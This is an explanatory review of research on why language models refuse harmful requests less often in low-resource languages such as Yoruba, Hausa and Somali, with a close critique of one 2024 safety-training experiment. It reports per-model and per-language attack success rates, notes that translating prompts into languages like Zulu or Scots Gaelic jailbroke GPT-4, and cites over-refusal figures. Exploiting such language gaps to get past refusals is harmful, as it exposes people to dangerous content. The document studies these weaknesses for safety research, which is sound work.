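# Whether Added Safety Data Can Help in Languages a Model Barely Understands

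## Low-resource languages and how models learn to refuse

Developers train the large language models they release to decline certain requests, such as requests for instructions on making a poison, and to answer the rest. Models refuse most reliably in English. They tend to refuse the same harmful request less often in low-resource languages, which are languages with little digital text, such as Yoruba or Burmese. GPT-4 had shown this gap by 2024, and many newer models still show it. Researchers disagree about what causes it, and so about whether more safety training would close it.

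### From predicting text to refusing requests

Training starts with pretraining on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next word or word fragment. The model gains most of its grasp of any language at this stage, and its pretraining exposure to a language is the amount of pretraining text in that language. After pretraining, the model does not yet reliably refuse requests.

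Models learn to refuse in later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with the answers they want it to reproduce. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to a request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. A reward model with a poor grasp of Yoruba will score Yoruba answers inaccurately, so weakness in a language can harm training both when the language model writes answers and when the reward model scores them.

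Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. For each pair of answers, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures these probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from drifting too far from it.

Examples that show or reward refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, at any of these later stages, are safety data.

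English leads at every stage, though developers publish too little to say by how much. Researchers usually estimate a language's share of pretraining data from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages in which English is by far the largest language. The shortage is easier to see in the later stages, which need people who can write or compare answers in the language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that most alignment methods depend on annotated datasets and human feedback that many languages lack. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, examined 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.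 Other developers may have done this work without reporting it, but published safety research also concentrates on English. The same survey counted 118 English-only safety papers in 2024 at one family of language-technology conferences, against 35 that covered any other language.

### What counts as low-resource

There is no agreed definition of a low-resource language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl. Languages with more than 1% of the archive are high-resource, those with 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those with less than 0.1% are low-resource. The high-resource tier has ten languages, including Polish and Japanese. Thai, Arabic and Hindi are medium-resource, and the low-resource tier consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

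Pratik Joshi and colleagues introduced a second scheme in 2020 that also takes account of labelled data, meaning text that people have annotated. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) describes its six classes. Class 5 languages have plenty of labelled and unlabelled text and strong institutional backing. Class 4 languages have abundant raw text but fewer labels, and class 3 languages have enough text to benefit from pretraining but too few labels. Class 2 languages have a small, growing set of labelled data, class 1 languages have very little data of any kind, and class 0 languages have almost no digital presence.

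Meta's translation project No Language Left Behind classed a language as low-resource if fewer than a million sentences with translations were publicly available.

These schemes disagree because they use different measures, none of which is the number of speakers. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, compares speaker numbers with resource classes. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has 5.1 million and is in class 3. Tajik has about eight times as many speakers as Bashkir, but both are in class 1. Ivanova criticizes PolyRefuse, an earlier set of translated test prompts, for presenting Polish (class 4) and Thai (class 3) as mid- or low-resource. In Ivanova's reading, Yoruba was the only unambiguously low-resource language among the 14 in PolyRefuse.

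A claim that a method works "in low-resource languages" may rest on results in Thai or in Tajik, so it helps to check which. Even a well-chosen resource tier is only a proxy for how much of the language a particular model saw in training, which is what matters.

### Testing a language the researchers do not speak

Most research teams cannot read most of the languages they test. They usually translate a list of harmful English prompts into the target language, collect the model's answers, translate those back into English, and have another language model judge whether each answer is harmful. Each of these steps adds its own errors.

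Translating the prompts can change what they ask for, and a prompt that is no longer harmful can't test refusal. Krasnodębska and colleagues list drift in meaning, bad grammar and culturally irrelevant content as common results of automatic translation. Yoruba spelling marks tone with accents, and Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TukaBench* that Google Translate did not reliably preserve them. Commercial language models were hard to use instead because they often refused to translate the harmful prompts. The remedy is to have people check the translations. For *AfriGuard*, a dataset in ten African languages by Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), reviewers checked each translation for fluency and for changes in its safe or unsafe intent.

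A model with a weak grasp of a language may repeat the prompt, wander off topic or produce broken text, none of which helps the person asking. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance", and it is easy to mistake for safety. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the non-harmful answers in English. In six other languages, the share ranged from 23.3% to 60.8%.

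Translating the answers back into English can then make them look more or less harmful than they are. A translation system may turn broken Igbo into smooth English, making a useless answer look usable, or it may drop the one detail that made an answer dangerous.

The last step is to judge the model's answers, and 23 of the 43 studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed used language models to do this. Azime and colleagues found that some candidate judges blocked the harmful text they were supposed to grade. Judges that do grade the text are less reliable in languages they handle poorly. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label answers as refused, harmful or off-target, and compared their majority verdict with GPT-4.1's. The two matched 79.8% of the time in Swahili, 60.6% in Yoruba and 57.0% in Amharic. Newer judges raised the average agreement over six languages from 65.1%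 to just under 70%. Aziz and colleagues report 92.5% agreement for their own judge in a 600-example audit, but that judge only had to decide whether an answer was a refusal, which is easier than sorting answers three ways.

Native speakers can replace the last two steps. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) used two native speakers per language to score answers in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, which limited coverage to 30% of the responses.

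### Three measures of safety

The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers with unsafe content:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ all harmful prompts

Lower is better, and 0% is perfect. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, in percentage points, so the best possible score is 100.

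Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The first refuses everything, and the second produces only gibberish. The third refuses 80 of the harmful prompts, gives unsafe answers to 15 and responds with gibberish to 5. It also refuses 10 of the harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
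| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Produces gibberish | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses most harmful prompts | 80% | 15% | 10% | 70 |

Selectivity ranks the three models sensibly, whereas attack success rate alone makes the two useless models look perfect and the only usable one look worst.

Both failures occur in practice. Aziz and colleagues tested AdaSteer, a method that alters a model's internal activity to induce refusals, on Llama-3.1-8B. In one set-up, the model refused 91.3% of harmful prompts in Burmese and 92.2% of harmless ones, for a selectivity of −0.9. Anyanwu and colleagues found a case similar to the gibberish one. Qwen3-32B had an attack success rate of 1% in Yoruba, the lowest they recorded in that language, but it also refused only 1% of the prompts, and native speakers judged that it had understood 8% of them.

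Selectivity has a weakness too, because it depends on which harmless prompts the testers choose. Some studies use ordinary requests, while others use requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, which makes the test much harder. *TukaBench*, for example, pairs a request for a guide to cheating in online exams with one for a guide to getting an edge in them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also measures over-refusal on harmless prompts from matched pairs, and counts only refusals on safety grounds. On the translated prompts in *TukaBench*, GPT-5.2 refused 99% of the harmful requests in English and 72% of the harmless ones, a selectivity of 27. Selectivity therefore can't be compared across studies that use different harmless prompts.

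### The gap in 2026

The gap is starkest in *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a small benchmark that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages: Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Each language had 14 prompts covering physical harm, poisons, targeted violence, and harmful requests under a historical or cultural pretext, and each prompt had an English counterpart with the same harmful intent. Faruna wrote the West African prompts directly in the target language, which avoids translation errors, and recorded whether the model refused each version.

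Faruna also defined a measure of the loss, Refusal Centroid Drift, as 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English). The published drift values are instead plain differences between the two rates, so the last column below gives values recalculated with the formula.

| Language | Refusal rate (approximate) | Drift as published | Drift by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
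| Yoruba | 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

A fall from 90% to 35% is large even with 14 prompts. The order of the four languages is much less certain, since only about three prompts separate Yoruba from Igala. Faruna thinks the order follows the amount of text online, with Yoruba ahead of Hausa, but Akinode and colleagues rank Hausa ahead of Yoruba.

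The design also makes it hard to tell what caused the fall. The English prompts are blunt, while the West African ones invoke folklore, royal authority or historical research, so the framing changes along with the language. Faruna detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so a refusal in Igbo could count as compliance and exaggerate the gap. Another rule treated very short answers as likely refusals, which tends to understate the gap. Poor understanding also remains a possible explanation, because the benchmark never measured comprehension. Faruna argues that native phrasing rules this out, but a model that cannot read Igala won't understand even a well-written Igala prompt.

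*TukaBench* provides stronger evidence because it tested 16 models with human-corrected prompts. On average, the models refused 78.1% of harmful prompts in English and 62.7% in six African languages, a smaller gap than Faruna's. Aziz and colleagues also found that refusals fell from tier to tier across 23 languages. But the average attack success rate in *TukaBench* was only slightly higher in the African languages than in English, at 17.2% compared with 15.8%. Most of the lost refusals became off-target answers, which rose from 6.1% to 20.1%.

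Average attack success rates hide large differences between models. With directly translated prompts, attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 2% of the time in English and 58% in Yoruba. For Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model from the same company, the rates were 2% and 7%.

Some of these failures, such as Qwen3-32B's in Yoruba, look like plain incomprehension, but others do not. Anyanwu and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of harmful prompts in English and 1% in Yoruba, while the attack success rate rose from 18% to 41%. Native speakers judged that the model had understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts. This comprehension score is rough, since the same model scored only 50% in English, but a model that writes usable harmful answers in Yoruba must have understood much of what it read.

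Lemofouet and colleagues blame both uneven pretraining and a shortage of preference data from native speakers. The two causes call for different fixes. A modest amount of safety data should help if models understand a language well enough but have seen too few refusals in it. If they barely understand the language, the same data may teach them little, and the money would be better spent on pretraining text.

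## The claim that pretraining is the bottleneck, and the experiment behind it

The case for spending on pretraining text rests largely on one experiment. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a single model on the same safety examples in ten languages, and it improved much less in the low-resource ones. They concluded that pretraining is the bottleneck because the model had seen too little text in these languages to learn much from safety examples. This is the comprehension explanation of the safety gap, and Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) still cited the experiment to support it.

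Shen and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument amounts to this:

Premise 1: The same amount of safety data reduces harm less in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

Premise 2: Neither the amount nor the quality of the low-resource safety data explains the difference.

Premise 3: Weak pretraining exposure to these languages does explain it.

Premise 4: With more pretraining exposure, safety data in these languages would work.

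Conclusion: Effort to make models safer in low-resource languages should go to pretraining.

Shen and colleagues' own wording is more tentative. They write that the problem "possibly" originates in pretraining, and they call adding low-resource text there a "sensible initial step". They measured only premise 1 directly. They reached premise 3 by elimination, so it is no stronger than premise 2.

### GPT-4 in 18 languages

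Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 first, and finished those experiments in August 2023. They took a list of harmful English prompts published by Andy Zou and colleagues and translated it with NLLB-1.3B, a fairly small translation model from the No Language Left Behind project. The same model translated GPT-4's answers back into English, and GPT-4 then judged them. An answer counted as harmful if it engaged with the request, harmless if it recognised the harm and refused, and irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the instruction. Two measures follow from these labels:

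harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful answers + harmless answers)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant answers ÷ all answers)

The harmful rate excludes irrelevant answers, while the attack success rate includes them in its total. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of answers that are relevant gives the attack success rate.

In nine high-resource languages, including Chinese, Russian and Turkish, GPT-4's harmful rate never exceeded 2% and its following rate never fell below 98%. The results were far worse in nine languages that No Language Left Behind classes as low-resource. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

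| Language | Harmful rate | Following rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 38% | 72% | 27% |
| Javanese | 34% | 79% | 27% |
| Hausa | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Maori | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Kamba | 28% | 65% | 18% |
| Luo | 28% | 75% | 21% |
| Urdu | 27% | 72% | 19% |
| Armenian | 26% | 82% | 21% |
| Halh Mongolian | 25% | 72% | 18% |
| Average | 30% | 74% | 22% |

The paper's text gives the low-resource averages as 35% and 80%, which do not match its table, but the gap is very large in both. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach reported the same weakness in GPT-4 in October 2023.

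None of this shows whether pretraining or later training was the cause, and OpenAI has not published how much Igbo text GPT-4 was trained on at either stage. To find out, Shen and colleagues needed a model they could train themselves.

### Training Llama 2 on translated safety data

They started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The base version has only been pretrained. They tested it in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and in five low-resource languages: Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh Mongolian and Kamba (spoken in Kenya).

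The safety data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of English conversations in which people marked the better of two answers. Shen and colleagues used NLLB-1.3B to translate it into the other languages, so each language had the same examples. They then tried several kinds of training.

In multilingual fine-tuning, they merged the examples from all ten languages and trained the model to reproduce the ethical answers.

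In the reinforcement learning variant, they first trained a multilingual reward model on the translated pairs. For a prompt *I* with a preferred answer *r⁺* and a rejected answer *r⁻*, the reward model *R* learns by minimising

−log σ(*R*(*I*, *r⁺*) − *R*(*I*, *r⁻*))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. The fine-tuned model then wrote new answers, and further training pushed it to maximise

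*R*(*I*, *r*) − β log(π(*r* | *I*) ÷ π₀(*r* | *I*))

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to its answer, and π₀ is the probability the fine-tuned model assigned to it before reinforcement learning. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the model for moving away from that fine-tuned model.

They also ran both methods once with only English data and once with only Kamba data. Finally, they tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's safety-trained version of the same base model. Meta has not disclosed which languages its safety data covered.

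The table gives harmful rates, in per cent, for the main variants.

| Language | Base | English-only fine-tuning | Kamba-only fine-tuning | Multilingual fine-tuning | Multilingual reinforcement learning | Meta's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 43 | 79 | 52 | 63 | 30 |
| Chinese | 76 | 68 | 71 | 59 | 69 | 43 |
| Spanish | 79 | 73 | 78 | 54 | 64 | 36 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 68 | 78 | 60 | 65 | 35 |
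| French | 70 | 76 | 68 | 62 | 69 | 34 |
| High-resource average | 77.4 | 65.6 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 66.0 | 35.6 |
| Halh Mongolian | 83 | 85 | 84 | 73 | 75 | 64 |
| Kamba | 74 | 76 | 75 | 73 | 78 | 44 |
| Igbo | 82 | 80 | 83 | 70 | 79 | 69 |
| Hausa | 89 | 85 | 87 | 69 | 78 | 49 |
| Urdu | 74 | 72 | 76 | 68 | 80 | 59 |
| Low-resource average | 80.4 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 70.6 | 78.0 | 57.0 |

(The paper prints 81.6 for English-only fine-tuning in the low-resource languages, but the five values average 79.6.)

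Before safety training, the harmful rate was nearly the same in high-resource and low-resource languages. Multilingual fine-tuning then cut it by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and by 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. The safety data had the same examples in every language, so Shen and colleagues ruled out data imbalance as the cause of the gap and turned to the only earlier stage, pretraining.

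The paper's most direct evidence for the comprehension explanation comes from training on Kamba alone. Fine-tuning on English alone halved the harmful rate in English, whereas fine-tuning on Kamba alone moved the rate in Kamba from 74% to 75%. Reinforcement learning on Kamba alone raised it to 78%. But Kamba is only one language, and it also responded least to the multilingual data, which lowered its harmful rate by one point. The paper includes no single-language run in Hausa or Igbo, which responded much better to that data.

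Another possible cause was LoRA, the training method used in these runs, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. These might have been too few to learn refusals in ten languages. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the multilingual fine-tuning with all the weights free to change. The harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 70.0%, compared with 70.6% under LoRA, so LoRA was not the cause. Full training did reduce the model's general ability, with its score on MT-Bench, a test scored out of 10, falling from 5.00 to 4.34.

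### The reward model

Reinforcement learning helped even less than fine-tuning in the low-resource languages, and Shen and colleagues traced this to the reward model. It picked the preferred answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where random guessing would give 50%. A technique meant to strengthen the reward model raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%, so a language model trained on its scores in a language such as Igbo would still get nearly random feedback.

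They blame weak pretraining for this failure too. But reinforcement learning also pushed the harmful rate back up in the high-resource languages, from 57.4% for the fine-tuned model it started from to 66.0%. In the low-resource languages the rate rose slightly less, from 70.6% to 78.0%. Since the method also made the model worse in English and French, we can't learn much from it about what is special to Hausa.

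The 49.4% is more informative, though it has at least two possible causes. *M-RewardBench* (2024), which tested reward models in 23 languages, found that they did better where the translations were better and in languages with more resources. A reward model could fail in Kamba because it has learned little of the language, or because the translated answers no longer differ as the English ones did.

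### How large the difference is

Shen and colleagues report improvements for high-resource languages that are all 3 points too large. They subtracted the three new harmful rates from 80.4, the starting rate for low-resource languages, instead of 77.4, the starting rate for high-resource languages.

| Training | Published fall, high-resource | Correct fall, high-resource | Fall, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
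| Multilingual fine-tuning | 23.0 | 20.0 | 9.8 |
| Multilingual reinforcement learning | 14.4 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Meta's chat model | 44.8 | 41.8 | 23.4 |

For low-resource languages, the running text instead understates the falls, describing the 9.8-point fall as less than 7% and the 2.4-point fall as zero. Both kinds of error make the gap look wider. Faruna repeats the rounded figures for Meta's chat model, 45% against 20%, although the endpoints give 41.8 and 23.4 points.

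Premise 1 still holds after the correction, since the low-resource languages gained only about half as much from multilingual fine-tuning. Part of the remaining difference comes from English, which improved by 34 points and was the only language in which neither the training examples nor the test prompts were translated. Without English, the average improvement is 16.5 points in the high-resource group, compared with 9.8 in the low-resource group.

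The 9.8-point improvement also suggests that the added safety data helped. English-only fine-tuning had changed the low-resource average by less than a point, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding other languages to the mix. The experiment does not show how much the low-resource examples contributed, because the mix also included Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French and was larger overall.

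The harmful rate is also limited because it covers only on-topic answers, and the base model gave few of them. Its following rate was 33.0% in the high-resource languages and 24.8% in the low-resource ones, and multilingual fine-tuning raised these only to 37.8% and 28.2%. Combining the two rates for each language shows the average outcome per 100 prompts.

| Model | Languages | Refused | Harmful | Irrelevant |
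|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | High-resource | 8 | 25 | 67 |
| Base | Low-resource | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | High-resource | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Low-resource | 8 | 20 | 72 |
| Meta's chat model | High-resource | 58 | 32 | 9 |
| Meta's chat model | Low-resource | 16 | 21 | 63 |

By this count, multilingual fine-tuning did not reduce the number of harmful answers in low-resource languages. It replaced a few irrelevant answers with refusals. In high-resource languages, Meta's chat model gave more harmful answers than the base model because it stayed on topic far more often. Attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of what the training taught. The harmful rate is fairer, but in the low-resource languages it covers only about a quarter of the answers.

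### Whether the pattern follows pretraining exposure

The results only loosely fit the claim that pretraining exposure decides how much a model learns from safety data, which predicts that the languages with the most text should improve the most. After multilingual fine-tuning, the harmful rate fell by 20 points in Hausa, more than in Chinese (17), Portuguese (16) or French (8). It fell by only 6 points in Urdu, although there is much more Urdu than Hausa on the web. Different starting points explain some of this. Hausa began at 89% and French at 70%, so Hausa had more room to improve. With five languages in each group, a few odd results are also to be expected.

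Meta's chat model is harder to reconcile with premise 3. It started from the same pretrained model, so it had the same pretraining exposure to every language. Yet its harmful rate was 40 points lower than the base model's in Hausa and 30 points lower in Kamba, where Kamba-only fine-tuning had achieved nothing. Pretraining evidently did not limit safety gains to the level that Shen and colleagues reached. Meta's later training was much more extensive than theirs, and it taught the model to follow instructions in general, not only to refuse. There is no way to know whether the improvement in Kamba spilled over from English or came from safety data in other languages.

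The best evidence in the paper that weak understanding matters also comes from the chat model. Its following rate rose to 90.8% in the high-resource languages but only to 36.8% in the low-resource ones, which widened the gap from 8 points in the base model to 54. Meta's training, whatever it contained, did not teach the model to give relevant answers in Igbo or Urdu.

### Poor translation as a rival explanation

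Shen and colleagues gave every language the same amount of safety data, which deals with half of premise 2, but they did not show that the data was equally good. NLLB-1.3B had far less training data for Kamba than for Spanish, and bad translations could produce the same results as weak understanding.

If the translator turned a clear refusal into broken Kamba, fine-tuning taught the model to write broken Kamba. If a harmful prompt lost its harmful meaning in translation, fine-tuning taught the model to refuse a harmless one. The reward model is more vulnerable to translation errors because it learns from the difference between two answers. When a translation blurs that difference, the label carries no information, and even a fluent reader would pick the answer labelled as better only close to 50% of the time.

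The two explanations are hard to separate by comparing languages, because a shortage of text weakens both the translator and the language model. A better test would keep the language model fixed and vary the quality of the translations, or have native speakers correct them. Shen and colleagues did neither. They concede that an imperfect translator may have added noise to the harmful and following rates measured in testing, and that they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation. They do not discuss how the same translator may have affected the training examples.

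Researchers who cite the experiment disagree about what it shows. Lemofouet and colleagues take it as evidence of uneven pretraining, while Faruna takes it as evidence that safety training favours high-resource languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, cite it as a case where errors in noisy data may have made a model less safe. They translated their own training data with Google Translate. Ordinary fine-tuning on it more than halved Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate in Bengali and Swahili on a translated version of Zou's prompts, but did not help in Swahili on a second set. Their model was also newer than the one in the original experiment, so better translation is only one possible reason for the better results.

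A Hindi study reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues suggests that translation quality matters. In that study, 40,000 translated examples filtered for quality aligned a model at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. But Hindi has far more text than Kamba, and filtering does not always help. *PolyGuard* (2025) removed low-quality translations from the training data of two safety classifiers (models that label text as safe or unsafe), which helped one and hurt the other. The suggested reason is that the test sets also contained poor translations, so a classifier trained on some was better prepared. Something similar could have happened in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where one translator produced both the training data and the test prompts. If so, bad translation did less damage than it might seem.

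The English original also had flaws. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of Anthropic's dataset, found quality issues and gaps in coverage. These may help explain why the model's harmful rate in English was still 52% after multilingual fine-tuning. They can't explain the gap between languages, since the data for every language inherited them.

Premise 2 is therefore unproven. Later training experiments test it better. One of them, *How I Aligned Your Model*, required translations to preserve harmful intent.

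### The ALMA comparison

For premise 4, Shen and colleagues needed a version of Llama 2 that had read more text in low-resource languages. They used ALMA, a translation system that Xu, Kim and colleagues built on Llama 2 by continued pretraining (*A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, 2023). They gave ALMA the same multilingual fine-tuning as the original model and compared the two.

| Starting model | Harmful rate, low-resource | Harmful rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource |
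|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 70.6% | 57.4% | 28.2% | 37.8% |
| ALMA | 68.2% | 55.0% | 29.8% | 40.0% |

The paper takes the lower harmful rates as a sign that more low-resource text in pretraining helps. That text should have helped low-resource languages most, but the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both high- and low-resource languages, and the following rate rose slightly more in the high-resource ones.

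The difference is also small enough that it could be due to chance. Shen and colleagues do not state how many prompts they used, but Zou's full list has 520. With a following rate of about 29%, the full list would give roughly 750 on-topic answers across the five low-resource languages. The standard error of a difference between two samples of that size is about 2.4 points, which is as large as the effect itself. With fewer prompts, it would be larger.

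The bigger problem is that ALMA's extra training included no text in any of the five low-resource languages. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in six languages: 22% Russian, 20% German, 19% Chinese, 17% English, 14% Czech and 8% Icelandic. Only English and Chinese are also among the ten languages in the safety experiment.

Shen and colleagues justify their choice by saying that ALMA was trained on Flores-200, a set of human translations that covers many low-resource languages. But Xu and colleagues used Flores-200 only in ALMA's second stage, when they trained it to translate between English and its other five languages, and they used none of the Hausa, Igbo or Kamba translations. The safety experiment used ALMA-7B-Pretrain, which, according to its Hugging Face page, had gone through only the first stage, training on single-language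 text. So the comparison does not test premise 4.

ALMA could have provided a real test in Icelandic. Llama-2-7B could barely translate from English into Icelandic, scoring 43.8 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. After both stages of ALMA's training, it scored 85.5, close to its score for German. Averaged over the five languages, most of the improvement in translating from English came from the first stage. Fine-tuning both Llama-2-7B and ALMA on the same Icelandic safety data would have shown whether the data helps more once a model knows the language. Shen and colleagues did not include Icelandic, but later studies of continued pretraining came closer to an answer.

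## What it means for a model to barely understand a language

The comprehension explanation depends on how well a model understands a language, which Shen and colleagues never measured directly. Their closest measure, the following rate, also falls when a model understands a request but can't write a relevant answer. "Understanding" covers several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.

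### Five abilities

Suppose someone asks a model in Yoruba how to poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught. The table lists the abilities involved in responding, each with an example of a model that has that ability but lacks the next.

| Ability | Meaning | A model that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the topic | Telling roughly what the request is about | It picks up "dog" and "poison" but cannot tell whether the person wants to kill the dog or protect it |
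| Grasping the intent | Working out what the person wants | It works out that the person wants to kill the dog but treats this like a request about killing weeds |
| Recognising harm | Having an internal state that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones | Its internal state marks the request as harmful, but it names a poison anyway |
| Producing a refusal | Declining the request | It gives a stock refusal in Yoruba but could not have written usable instructions |
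| Producing a competent harmful answer | Writing relevant, accurate text that would help the person | – |

The order is not strict. A model that refuses every request containing the word "poison" needs only the topic.

In ordinary language tests, some of these abilities decline more than others outside English. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models in English and 14 African languages. One task was to sort text by general topic, and another was to sort short requests into 40 intents, such as freezing a bank account. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 88% in English to 62% in the African languages on topics, and from 85% to 37% on intents. GPT-4o lost less than 10 points on either task, but its score on maths word problems fell from 89% to 57%. "Intent" in this test means an everyday purpose, so the scores don't measure whether a model recognises harm.

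### Whether a model can comply with a request it does not understand

An obvious objection to the comprehension explanation is that weak understanding should make models useless in Igbo rather than dangerous, because a model that can't understand a request for a poison can't supply one.

The usual reply is that complying takes less understanding than judging when to refuse. A model that recognizes only "dog" and "poison" in a request can still list poisons, because it learned about them mostly from English text. To refuse at the right times, it must also distinguish a request for help poisoning a dog from a dog owner's question about which poisons to lock away. The two requests share most of their important words, so a model that barely understands the language is likely to miss their difference in purpose.

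Added safety data works only for a model that at least gets the gist of a prompt. Below that level, the model's answers become irrelevant, as they often do in Somali. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four models 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali, and later added 50 harmless Somali prompts to check basic competence. Answers counted as "unclear" if they were off-topic, incoherent or in an unrelated language.

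| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Somali | Refusals, Somali | Unclear answers, Somali | Harmless Somali prompts answered on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 62% |
| Aya-23-8B | 17 | 4 | 5 | 91 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 12 | 7 | 81 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 25 | 71 | 0% |

The objection is mostly right for three of the four models, which answered few harmful Somali prompts because they could answer few Somali prompts of any kind. Qwen refused a quarter of the harmful prompts even though none of its answers to the harmless ones was on topic, so a model can refuse in a language in which it cannot hold a conversation.

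How safe a model looks in these results depends on how testers count unclear answers. By attack success rate, Aya looks safer in Somali (4%) than in English (17%). If testers instead counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, Aya's rate in Somali would be 95%. Because Aya's Somali answers are mostly nonsense, neither figure describes its behavior accurately.

A model can understand a question and still give an irrelevant answer. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested harmful prompts in Punjabi and reports that attacks succeeded substantially more often when the model wrote its answers in English. The model must have understood many of the Punjabi prompts well enough to comply, but its weak written Punjabi had hidden this.

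### Whether danger peaks at middling comprehension

If a gist is enough to comply but judging intent takes more, a model should be most dangerous in languages it half understands. As comprehension improves, more of its answers should be relevant, but a smaller share of the relevant ones should be harmful. The attack success rate, which is the product of the two shares, can then peak in between. With made-up numbers:

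| Comprehension | Relevant answers | Harmful share of relevant answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Middling | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Strong | 100% | 2% | 2% |

More pretraining text could then make a model more dangerous in a language before it made it safer.

Several studies suggest that jailbreaks can succeed less often when a model understands a language too poorly to answer coherently. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) got harmful answers from GPT-4 less than 1% of the time in English and nearly half the time in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The rates were lower in Hmong and Guarani, where GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the prompt. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested models with at most 5 billion parameters. The multilingual models were relatively vulnerable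 in Arabic and Korean, which the study classes as medium-resource. The English-only models were generally less vulnerable in low-resource languages such as Swahili than in high-resource ones. The study attributes this to their inability to write coherent text in the low-resource languages.

The Somali results also fit once the quality of the harmful answers is considered. Dahir read all 30 and found nine coherent passages, all from Gemma, the model with the best Somali. Gemma had given no harmful answers in English. The models come from different companies, though, so they differ in more than comprehension.

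*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded about 8% of the time in high-resource languages, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba, and that the success rate did not fall in the model's weakest languages. But after filtering out answers that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, it counted any non-refusal as a success, including fluent text unrelated to the request. Given how the same Llama model performed in Somali, many of the Yoruba successes could be irrelevant text.

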